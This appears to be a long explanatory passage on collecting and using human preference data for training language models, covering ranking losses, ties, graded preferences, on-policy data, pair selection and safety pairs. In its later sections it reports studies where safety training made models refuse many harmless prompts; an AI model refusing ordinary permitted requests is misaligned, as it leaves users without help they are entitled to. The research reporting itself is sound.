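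Multiplying the six pairwise probabilities gives 0.289 instead. This treats the pairs as independent, so some probability goes to cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. Plackett-Luce avoids this problem, but it assumes that annotators pick the best response first, then the best of those left. An annotator might instead start by rejecting D because it is dangerous, and repeatedly removing the worst response generally gives different probabilities. Ties are also awkward because the basic formula needs a complete order, whereas a pairwise loss can skip a tied pair.

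The same idea works without a reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues derived a version of DPO for whole rankings.

### Ties

Ouyang and colleagues encouraged annotators to mark responses of similar quality as tied, then dropped the ties from training. This discards useful evidence, because tied responses should get similar scores, and a reward model trained without the ties may score them far apart. Christiano and colleagues kept this information in their comparisons of video clips by counting a tie as half a win for each side, which makes the loss lowest when the two scores are equal.

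Bai and colleagues had annotators mark how strongly they preferred one response over the other, on what Lambert describes as an eight-point scale with no midpoint for a tie. They discarded comparisons at the weakest strength and weighted the rest equally, however strong the preference.

Forcing annotators to choose doesn't eliminate close calls. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an NVIDIA dataset, left out the tie option to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look harder for differences. Three to five people judged each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The researchers averaged the three closest judgments and rounded the result. If two annotators slightly preferred the first response and one slightly preferred the second, the average was −1/3, which rounds to zero. The result was zero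 for 22% of the samples, which the researchers excluded from training. Close calls had become disagreements between annotators, which are visible only when several people judge the same pair.

### Using strength of preference in training

According to Lambert, developers most often reduce graded preferences to a winner and a loser. Meta tried to use more of the information in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of chat models. Annotators marked the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included being unsure). The researchers turned these levels into a margin $m$ and subtracted it inside the reward-model loss:

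$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

They tested a small set of margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from strongest to weakest preference) and a large set (3, 2, 1 and 0). Suppose A currently scores 1 more than D, and the annotator marked A as significantly better. Without a margin, the loss is 0.313 and the gradient is 0.269. With a margin of 3, the loss is 2.127 and the gradient is 0.881, so the update is more than three times as large. With the margin, training also keeps widening a gap that is already large. At a gap of 4, the gradient is 0.018 without the margin and 0.269 with it.

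Margins made the Llama 2 reward model more accurate on pairs whose responses clearly differed, and larger margins helped more. They also pushed scores toward two extremes. This is a drawback if the scores are used to train a policy, because the gap between two scores no longer translates directly into the odds that one response is preferred to the other. Lambert reports that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements as it scaled up.

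Other results are mixed. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculated the strength of each preference instead of asking annotators for it. Adding a margin to all the data improved the reward model. On the 10% of the data with the strongest preferences, the margin alone brought only minor gains because those responses already differed so much. In *Skywork-Reward* (2024), the plain Bradley-Terry loss had the highest average score of the variants tested.

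Wang and colleagues proposed moving the strength outside the logarithm:

$$L = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A preference of strength 3 then counts as if the same pair had appeared three times, so it produces larger updates without requiring the two responses' scores to differ by any particular amount. In the paper's tests, reward models trained with the margin loss and the plain loss both scored 91.5 on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model favours the better of two responses. The model trained with the weighted loss scored 92.7. Strength may therefore be more useful as a weight than as a required gap, although this comparison used one dataset and one benchmark.

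Any use of strength also assumes that "much better" means roughly the same thing to different people. NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), gives reason to doubt that. It used one company's annotators for general, science and coding prompts and another's for prompts in languages other than English. The first company's judgments clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while the second company's clustered around no overall preference. The researchers suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgments, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and given the models less room to differ. If the first explanation is right, weighting by strength would give the first company's prompts more influence because of how its annotators were trained.

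### The case for and against scores

In the best case, a score out of ten contains more information than a choice between two responses, and it applies to each response on its own. An annotator could score both responses in a pair 1 to record that both were unacceptable, which a comparison doesn't allow.

Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 in an early version of their project and gave them up. People found it hard to make fine numerical distinctions consistently, and the researchers ran into several further problems:

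- Two good annotators often used the scale differently. One might give 6 and 8 where another gave 3 and 7, so the researchers had to convert their scores to a common scale.
- Scores tended to bunch around a few values. If most responses get a 7 or an 8, an annotator who enters those numbers without reading can pass the quality checks.
- Scores drifted during training. As the policy changed, annotators adjusted to its new output, so the same number could mean different things in different weeks.

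Comparisons avoid most of these problems, since the two annotators in the first case agree about which response is better. In tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute numbers. The drift is a good reason to doubt scores collected over months, but it matters less in a short project with a fixed set of responses.

Wang and colleagues could compare the formats more directly because their annotators used both on the same responses. Annotators first rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then recorded which response they preferred, how strongly, and why. The researchers removed ties and pairs with wide disagreement, which left 7,118 pairs.

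The two kinds of judgment matched closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the strength of preference. This is partly expected, since annotators had just scored the responses when they compared them. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time. For instance, B and C in the wine example both scored 4, with a slight preference for B.

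The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. A model trained to predict helpfulness scores reached 93.0 on RewardBench. The best model trained on preferences alone, which used the weighted loss, reached 92.7. A model trained on the scores and then on the preferences reached 93.7. The researchers concluded that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the data. The modest gain from combining the two suggests that each format contains some information the other lacks.

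Differences of less than one point here are weak evidence. Wang and colleagues themselves dropped RewardBench in the *HelpSteer3-Preference* paper because the top models were scoring above 95% and some of its pairs contained giveaways. In some mathematics pairs, for example, the preferred response put the answer in a box and the rejected one didn't. It is safer to conclude that when several trained annotators rate each response, their scores can be about as useful for training as their preferences.

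Scores and pairwise preferences are not interchangeable. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues converted scores into pairs and got comparatively poor results from Bradley-Terry training. Models trained on the two formats also suit different uses. The score-trained model's outputs usually stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can use it to discard every response below a threshold. The best preference-trained model's outputs ran from −33.5 to 2.7 and were meaningful only relative to its outputs for other responses to the same prompt.

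The written explanations were less useful for training. A model trained to write the full justification before naming the better response scored 88.1, while one trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. The researchers point out that the dataset was small and the explanations free-form, so a more structured version might do better.

For many projects, a sensible compromise is to have annotators compare responses and also answer one question about absolute quality. Annotators for both HelpSteer datasets could select "neither response is valid" when picking a winner would be pointless, and the researchers used this option to exclude bad data. A developer working on harmful output would have good reason to keep those cases and add an acceptable response to each.

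Some recent projects collect both scores and rankings. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts gave detailed scores and overall pairwise rankings to responses from a search assistant on the social platform RedNote. The researchers used these judgments to calibrate AI judges, which then scored responses during training.

### The larger HelpSteer dataset

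*HelpSteer3-Preference* keeps the graded comparisons of its predecessor but has 40,476 samples instead of 9,125 (both counts include ties). About 46% are general prompts. The rest cover science and mathematics, code in 14 programming languages, and conversations in 13 natural languages. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and code annotators needed software engineering experience.

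Wang and colleagues took prompts from collections of real chatbot conversations and generated each pair of responses with two different models. They discarded a pair if any annotator called both responses invalid, or if the three closest judgments were more than two points apart. They also filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses, so a model can learn little about harmful requests from the dataset.

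More data did not always help. A reward model trained only on the multilingual samples scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, while one trained the same way on the whole dataset scored 78.5%. The researchers attribute this to differences in how strongly the subsets taught the model to respond to length and formatting.

### Comparisons within a conversation

A chat assistant also has to respond well to follow-up questions. In Bai and colleagues' dialogues, the response an annotator chose at each turn became part of the conversation. If an annotator picked A over C for the wine stain, they might then write that the jumper was still pink, and the model would produce two new responses to the exchange so far. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons.

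This gives annotators a realistic task, because they judge responses to questions they actually asked. But when they always continue from the more helpful response, later prompts come mostly from conversations that are going well. Nothing follows C, for example, so the model isn't trained to recover from an unhelpful start.

Developers can unroll a conversation into several training examples, each with the earlier turns as its prompt. Lambert warns that doing this carelessly can bias the data. Like the pairs from an InstructGPT ranking, these comparisons aren't independent, because they share an annotator, a topic and much of their text.

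The HelpSteer researchers asked annotators to judge only the last response in a conversation. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, they took the user's messages from existing conversations and had models write the assistant's earlier turns. Several people can then easily judge the same pair, which is impractical when each annotator's choices lead to a different conversation. The drawback is that a user's later message may not fit the assistant turn before it, which the user never read.

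Lambert also asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the responses to it. Someone else might be less swayed by a response that agrees with the writer's views. But handing each turn to another person would delay a live conversation, so the turn-by-turn format more or less requires one person to do both.

### The effect of the interface

Annotators' judgments can also depend on how the screen presents the task. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) tested this at Google with six trained annotators. In the old interface, annotators picked the best of five summaries. In the new one, they ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked, and could click a word to highlight it throughout the article and summaries. They judged 500 documents with each interface, with three annotators per document.

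The researchers had designed the new interface with the annotators' help, but agreement on the best summary fell from 0.59 to 0.46 (where 1 is perfect). It recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. The task had changed along with the interface, and the annotators had used the old one for at least six months, so the study can't separate the effect of the design from the effects of ranking and unfamiliarity. The results do suggest that asking for a ranking can make even the top choice less consistent, a drawback to weigh against the extra pairs that ranking produces.

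All six annotators said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it and another accounted for 509 of the 1,836 highlighted words. The researchers suspect that people may praise a tool to please their employer, so they recommend looking at what annotators do as well as what they say. They also found that agreement between annotators was related to how often they changed their top choice before submitting. Logging those changes could help identify close calls without asking annotators to rate how strong their preferences are.

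## Which responses should be compared?

A comparison can only teach a model about the differences between its two responses. In the wine-stained jumper example, if the responses differ only in whether they recommend "cool" or "cold" water, annotators will split about evenly and each label will be nearly random. If one response gives good advice and the other is a string of random letters, everyone will choose the first, but a reward model that already scores gibberish low will learn almost nothing from another such label.

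The Bradley-Terry model shows how large the loss is at either extreme. Suppose two responses differ in one quality, such as clarity, by an amount $d$, and training has to estimate the weight $w$ that annotators give to it. The gap in scores is $wd$, and the information that one label carries about $w$ is

$$I = d^2\,p(1-p), \qquad p = \sigma(wd)$$

With $w$ at 1, a difference of 0.1 gives 0.0025 units of information and a difference of 10 gives 0.0045. The best difference is about 2.4, which gives 0.44, roughly a hundred times as much as either. At that difference, annotators choose the clearer response 92% of the time. Real responses differ in many ways at once, so 92% isn't a target, but this result suggests that a useful pair has a difference most people can see.

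The preferred response doesn't have to be good. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF book, Lambert points out that even when every response to a prompt is wrong, a model can still learn from which one is less wrong. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which even the preferred response came from a weaker, 3-billion-parameter model. The trained model scored 0.4 points higher on average than one trained on the Tülu 3 dataset, whose preferred responses were much better. When the preferred responses came from another small model, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose by 5.5 points, although that small model was worse at those problems than the model being trained.

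### Where prompts come from

Prompts can come from users, annotators or other models. For InstructGPT, most came from customers trying out models on OpenAI's website. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers have disclosed about their training data, notes that OpenAI removed duplicates and personal information and limited the number of prompts per user. The survey found no such details for GPT-4 and later work.

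Anthropic's annotators wrote their own prompts. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition, and suspected that this pushed experienced annotators toward more esoteric topics. For the reinforcement learning stage, the researchers also gave a language model about ten good human prompts and had it write more. This added 369,000 prompts to the 137,000 from the comparison data. Policies learned about equally fast from human-written and model-written prompts, so the researchers combined them for variety.

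Real users' prompts reflect what people want from a model, but many of them may be too easy to improve it much. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes selecting prompts that the SFT model answers poorly and generating varied responses to them. An AI filter then removes noisy pairs, and people label a modest number of the rest.

### On-policy data

On-policy data consists of comparisons between responses from the model being trained or a close relative. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means output from the latest version of the policy. Lambert explains that people who collect preference data use it more loosely to mean responses from the current family of models.

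The KL penalty limits how far a policy can move from text that the reward model scores reliably. With on-policy data, the reward model instead learns from the policy's current responses, and annotators focus on mistakes the policy actually makes.

Lambert says that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, although several developers have collected data in repeated rounds, including Meta, which used 14 for Llama 2. Vendors typically deliver human data weekly, over perhaps six weeks for a small contract. A team whose training isn't working by then may have to keep buying comparisons of responses from a model it has little confidence in.

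### Anthropic's three rounds of collection

Bai and colleagues collected their 2022 data in three rounds, using responses from a better system each time. We refer to the harmlessness conversations below as red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
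| A language model that behaved as if prompted with sample conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| The same model, with an early reward model selecting from (usually) 16 samples | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Models trained with RLHF, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | none | 67% |

Nearly all the red-teaming data came from the first round, when annotators chose the worse response, so the dataset has few good responses to harmful requests.

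The researchers had noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and blamed a shortage of excellent responses in the data. They therefore had annotators compare responses from the best policies available, retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far, trained new policies and repeated the process. RLHF makes a model's output less varied, which risked making the new pairs more alike, so they deployed several versions of the policy at once.

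Annotators clearly preferred the final models to those trained on only the first two rounds, but the final models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore ran a controlled test for helpfulness. Using the same settings, they trained one policy on the 44,000 first-round comparisons and another on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each round. Annotators preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

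This is good evidence that newer responses helped, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates. A third of the mixture came from the best-of-16 round, and the mixture was also more varied. The reinforcement learning prompts also differed, because they came partly from each policy's own comparison data. Bai and colleagues believe their annotators probably improved during the project too, which would favour the later rounds.

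The last column of the table shows how often the final reward model scored the annotators' preferred response higher. Accuracy fell from 74% to 67% as the responses improved. Two strong responses tend to be closer in quality and can differ in subtler ways. The reward model had also seen fewer such pairs. Some of the fall might remain even with a perfect reward model, because people's choices between two good responses are harder to predict. The researchers expected diminishing returns from further training for similar reasons.

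### When fresh responses help

Three years earlier, Ziegler and colleagues had found that the value of fresh data depended on the task. In one version of their experiment, annotators judged only the original model's output. In the other, they kept judging the current policy's output while the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times.

For story continuations, with 5,000 judgments each, fresh data made no real difference. The two versions tied at 50% for cheerful text, and the version with fresh data won 52% of the time for vivid description. For summaries, with 60,000 judgments each, the version with fresh data won 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). The researchers suggest that the style tasks needed little data because a pretrained model can learn to recognize sentiment from a few examples.

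The summarization results are noisy. On Reddit posts, a policy trained with 60,000 judgments beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Continuous collection also meant that a bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and that careless annotators' work could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting data in batches instead, which is close to what Anthropic later did.

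The best choice also depends on the starting model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training on a model's own responses with training on a fixed dataset of other models' responses. A model called PairRM supplied all the preference labels. The score was how often each trained model beat a set of reference responses, corrected for length. Llama-3 gained 9.5 points from its own responses and 3.1 from the fixed dataset. Zephyr, which started out weaker, gained 5.6 from its own responses and 12.7 from the fixed dataset. But after a round of training on the fixed dataset, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses and only 3.0 from more of the fixed data.

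Sun and colleagues propose that models need varied pairs early in training and high-quality pairs later. This fits the results. It is also plausible, because if all of a weak model's responses share a fault, labellers comparing them can't choose one without it. A developer starting from a weak model could therefore begin with other models' responses and switch to the model's own (on-policy) responses once they are good enough.

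A reward model also has to suit the policy it trains. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained the same policy with 17 different reward models. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Reward models that started from a similar language model to the policy and learned from similar prompts generally raised that average to about DPO's 60.3, even though their own scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Results were significantly worse when the reward model started from a different language model or learned from different prompts. Some of the reward models that scored highest on RewardBench 2 improved the policy only slightly.

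Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to follow the recipe of a good reward model instead of using the model itself. Lambert cites their work as evidence for using on-policy data, but the support is indirect because the experiments varied the reward model's starting point and dataset and did not separately test the source of the responses.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Generating responses costs less than having people label them. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, so a developer can generate many responses and pay for labels only on the most useful pairs, which is called active selection.

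Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, studied how to choose response pairs before labelling begins, since developers often send data to annotators in batches. They proved upper and lower limits on how far a DPO-trained policy falls short of the best one. The choice of pairs affects both limits through a single matrix, which measures how well the labels determine the parameters that matter for the final policy. In tests that included Anthropic's data, their selection method made better use of a fixed number of labels than common rules did.

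*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compared selection rules on a larger scale. For each prompt, 30 models wrote a response. A reward model estimated each response's quality and how uncertain that estimate was, and a rule picked two responses for labelling. The researchers then updated the reward model and moved on to the next batch. To evaluate each rule, they used its pairs to train a separate reward model and to train a policy with DPO. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

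| Rule for picking the pair | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that each might be the best (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One that might be the best and one that might be the worst (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| The largest gap that the estimates allow (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
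| Always a large model against a tiny one, with no labelling (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Methods for finding the best response were poor at choosing useful pairs because they often matched two strong responses. Selecting pairs with a large gap in quality worked much better. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs produced better policies than training on 60,000 random pairs, though reward models needed about 40,000. Always comparing responses from the same two models worked for DPO but produced a poor reward model, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety.

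A language model labeled the response pairs behind these results. It scored each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average was preferred. Melikidze and colleagues used a model to make large, controlled comparisons affordable, and leave human annotation to future work. The reduction they found is therefore in the number of model labels needed. People compare responses side by side and may miss a factual error that the model would penalize, so they could find two responses close in quality when the model scored them far apart. Large gaps might be even more valuable with human annotators, who make mistakes on close pairs, but the experiment can't test this without human labels. The largest gains were also on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a model as the judge.

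Active selection doesn't always improve on random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also used models as annotators, but drew every response from the policy in training. Its method chose the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. This didn't consistently produce a higher win rate than random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. With one small model, it did prevent some training runs from badly damaging the model's general abilities.

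The different pools of responses may explain much of the contrast. Responses from thirty models of very different sizes vary widely, while responses from a single policy may be too similar for careful selection to matter. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so other methods could still do better.

### Users as annotators

Developers can also get comparisons from the people who use their products. OpenAI occasionally shows ChatGPT users two responses to the same prompt and asks which is better. Users know what they meant by the prompt and may know the subject better than a hired annotator. But they have little reason to read both responses carefully, and the pairs can be poor. Lambert once received two responses from test versions of ChatGPT that were nearly identical in content.

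The usual checks don't work here, because a company can't choose a user's questions or make them answer the same one twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other. If careful people prefer the stronger model's response with probability $\mu$, a given user chooses it with probability

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

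where $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.74 and a user makes 50 choices. An attentive user would pick the stronger model about 37 times, and a random clicker about 25 times. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then uses each person's record to estimate theirs. The company can drop the least attentive users without reading their conversations. It does need an estimate of $\mu$, which experts could provide by labelling a few dozen pairs.

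In the main tests, Cai and Li kept the most attentive 80% of users and trained a model on their choices with DPO. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate over the original model from 67% to 73% in the best case and from 67% to 68% in the worst. When both responses came from the same model, filtering made no difference because it could not distinguish attentive users from careless ones. Cai and Li recommend a moderate difference between the models, although the filtered win rate was 64% at both $\mu = 0.74$ and $\mu = 0.98$.

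These tests used 400 simulated users, with a reward model making the attentive choices. Real users disagree for good reasons, and someone who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's shorter responses would look careless, so the filter would remove their data. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users to reduce this problem. An attentive choice can also be unsafe to train on. A user who wants help writing a scam email may read both responses closely and choose the one that would fool more people.

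## Why pair a harmful response with a harmless one?

A comparison between two scam emails can't teach a model to decline. The training data must also include harmless responses to harmful requests. One option is to write these responses and fine-tune the model on them. Many developers instead pair each one with a harmful response, which takes more work and puts harmful text into the training data. The argument for pairing is that the contrast contains information that the harmless response alone lacks.

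### What imitation leaves out

SFT makes the demonstrated response more likely. Probabilities add up to one, so all other responses together become less likely, but a demonstration doesn't indicate which of them are wrong. A bad response that resembles the demonstration can even become more likely. For example, good and harmful responses about getting into a locked house share much of their vocabulary, such as "door", "lock" and "key", and often a patient tone.

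Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) observed this in *ORPO* when they fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on only the preferred responses from Anthropic's public comparisons. The probability of the rejected responses, which they had left out of training, rose along with that of the preferred ones, and some rejected responses ended up more likely than the preferred ones. The model was tiny, and many of Anthropic's pairs differ only slightly. A larger model trained on clear refusals might separate the two better, but the SFT loss still wouldn't penalize the rejected response.

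Pairing a harmful response with a harmless one penalises the harmful response and also holds the topic fixed. Suppose a developer labelled harmless responses about baking as good and harmful responses about burglary as bad. A reward model could separate them by detecting words about locks, and would then give a low score to a locksmith's advice. If both responses answer the same prompt, words about locks are likely to appear in both. Anything that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the Bradley-Terry model, so training has to use the differences between the responses.

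Ideally, the main difference between the paired responses is that one assists harm and the other doesn't, but they can also differ in length, tone or authorship. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two kinds of safety pair for a small language model. In the first, a person wrote the preferred response, which was a refusal, and the model generated the rejected one. Training on these pairs made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. The developers then used a system prompt to make the model generate its own refusals, and training on those avoided both problems. They attribute the difference to the model assigning very low probability to the human-written refusals. When the model generates the refusals, the two responses in a pair are also more similar in style, so whether they assist harm makes up more of the difference between them.

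### How training pushes the two responses apart

For one demonstration $y_w$, SFT changes the model's parameters in the direction

$$\nabla \log \pi(y_w\mid x)$$

which makes that response more likely. DPO uses the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(s_l - s_w)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the DPO scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The bracket contains the SFT direction for the preferred response minus the SFT direction for the rejected one. Whatever the two gradients have in common, such as a push toward words about locks, cancels out.

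The factor $\sigma(s_l - s_w)$ makes the training update largest when the scores are in the wrong order. It is 0.88 when the harmful response scores 2 more than the refusal, 0.5 when the scores are equal, and 0.12 when the refusal scores 2 more, so pairs the model already separates correctly change it little.

In DPO, "the wrong order" refers to scores that measure change since the start of training, so every pair starts with a factor of 0.5, even if the model is a thousand times more likely to comply than to refuse. Hong and colleagues' own method, ORPO, adds a comparison term to the SFT loss and calculates the factor from the model's current odds instead. The factor is 0.9 if the odds of the harmful response are nine times those of the refusal, and 0.1 if the odds are reversed.

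### Three responses to one request

A user asks for help getting into a neighbour's house while the neighbour is away. Consider three responses:

- **A** complies and explains how to get in.
- **B** says "I can't help with that" and stops.
- **C** declines to help with entering someone else's home, but adds that if the user is locked out of their own, a locksmith or the landlord can help once they show that they live there.

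Suppose annotators record that B beats A and that C beats A. A reward model that scores A, B and C at −2, 2 and 1 has a total loss of 0.067 on these two comparisons, and the loss stays the same if B and C swap scores. The comparisons therefore train the reward model to score A low, but not to score the more useful refusal above the other.

Whether B or C scores higher then depends on other factors, such as which was more likely before training or which is easier to learn. Adding the comparison "C beats B" favors C, because it adds 0.313 to the loss if C has the higher score and 1.313 if B does.

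In Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming data, annotators had picked the worse response at each turn. Bai and colleagues write that models could therefore learn only what not to do from the data. They wanted models to learn what they called "hostage negotiation", which means explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps persuading the user to drop it. They recommended that future annotators choose the best available response instead.

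A demonstration of C would also have filled the gap, because SFT directly makes C more likely. Demonstrations and pairs therefore complement each other, since a demonstration shows the model what to produce and a pair trains it away from a particular mistake.

### Reward models trained on only one goal

Bai and colleagues also tested whether a reward model could learn to avoid harm from helpfulness data alone. They trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of helpfulness data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did significantly worse than chance on the other kind of comparison.

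If the helpfulness data contained no information about harm, accuracy would have been about 50%. Results below that mean the reward models had learned to score the more harmful response higher. A reward model trained to favour thorough, practical advice will tend to score A above B, because A does what the user asked. One trained only on harmlessness can learn to score evasive responses higher, even when someone asks for a recipe.

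Mixing the two kinds of data largely solved the problem, especially for large models. In another test, when the researchers gave harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight as before, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that a reward model may first classify the request and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models do this better.

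The policies showed the same pattern. Annotators found it far easier to provoke harmful behaviour from policies trained only on helpfulness than from policies trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the latter were still very helpful. This is good evidence that a developer needs data about harm, but it doesn't show that the data has to come in pairs, because the experiment didn't include a policy that learned harmlessness from demonstrations.

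The conflict also affects datasets in which people judged helpfulness and safety separately, since the response they found more helpful may be the unsafe one. *BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which corrects this before training by swapping the preferred and rejected responses when the preferred one is unsafe and the rejected one is safe. SafeDPO also adds a margin to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response.

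### Demonstrations against pairs

Outside safety, there is direct evidence that training on pairs can improve a model even when imitating the preferred responses makes it worse. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tested an 8-billion-parameter model using responses from weaker models. The model started with an average benchmark score of 63.9. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses lowered the score to 56.1, but DPO on the same responses, each paired with a worse one, raised it to 64.5. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, found something similar for reasoning. Further SFT on a larger model's responses made the Olmo model worse, but pairing those responses with a much smaller model's and training with DPO improved it.

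In a toy experiment from the delta learning project, a model learned from response pairs that more bold headings were better, but not how many to write. It normally wrote about 5.9 per response. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Safety pairs that always favour the more cautious response could similarly make a model more cautious than intended.

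Demonstrations alone can make a model much safer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the fine-tuning data and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. SFT can make a harmful response less likely without training on one. When it makes the opening of a refusal more likely, much of the probability comes from the opening the model would otherwise have used, which may be the start of a compliant response. Safe and unsafe responses usually diverge early, as *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) points out, so a learned refusal can depend largely on its first few words.

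Recent studies that add pairs to demonstrations have mixed results. For *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models and tested them on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless Arabic prompts. SFT on refusals alone soon made every model refuse more than 80% of the harmless prompts. Mixing in helpful demonstrations worked much better. The researchers then applied DPO with 20,000 pairs. In half of them, a refusal beat a harmful response, and in the other half, a helpful answer to a harmless prompt beat a refusal. The table shows the four models with directly comparable results. Each cell gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful prompts refused.

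| Model | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 16.5% / 92.3% | 16.3% / 88.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 22.0% / 92.8% | 31.3% / 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.9% / 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.6% / 92.4% | 13.7% / 89.5% |

DPO didn't improve both refusal rates for any of the four models. Both rates fell for three models and rose for Llama. Refusal rates can't be used to distinguish B from C, and a response that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. People checked 44 such responses to harmful prompts and found that 25 were harmful. The rest included confused answers, partial refusals and safe redirections.

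A study of Hausa, a West African language, at first seems to offer stronger support for pairs. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 machine-translated examples that people had corrected. The model then refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses, lowered this to 11.0%. The researchers conclude that a model learns how to refuse from SFT and when to refuse from DPO.

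The other results suggest a less favorable explanation, that DPO may have mostly undone the effects of SFT. Before any training, the model refused 9.6% of harmless prompts and scored 0.256 for helpfulness and 0.021 for the quality of its refusals, both out of 1. SFT alone raised the quality of refusals to 0.238, but after SFT and DPO, the model scored 0.023 for refusal quality and 0.255 for helpfulness. The study also can't show which method makes a model safer, because an AI judge counted every version, including the untrained one, as refusing all 500 harmful prompts. The untrained model apparently got this result because its Hausa was too poor to produce anything harmful.

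Lemofouet and colleagues also tried adding 7,000 uncorrected machine-translated examples. Refusals of harmless prompts after SFT fell considerably, to 24.5%, but the rate after DPO stayed at 11.0%. The researchers point out that each extra pair contained two safe responses of different quality, so the pairs added little information about the boundary between safe and unsafe responses.

DPO can also fail to change behaviour at all. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes three failed attempts to stop the model from complying with harmful requests, including one that used the model's own responses. According to the report, when the dataset is small and the tendency to comply is strong, DPO can separate the training pairs perfectly yet leave the model's free-form responses unchanged. Developers need to test what the model writes, because a good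 training loss doesn't show that it has become safer.

The Olmo 3 results fit a small or inconsistent effect, though the developers didn't design the experiments to test this. After DPO, the 32-billion-parameter chat model's safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9, while the 7-billion-parameter version's rose from 89.5 to 89.9. The reasoning versions gained 0.5 and 1.9 points. Only about 12,000 of the 200,000 DPO prompts for the reasoning models concerned safety, and the preferred response came from the larger of two models whether or not that response was safer.

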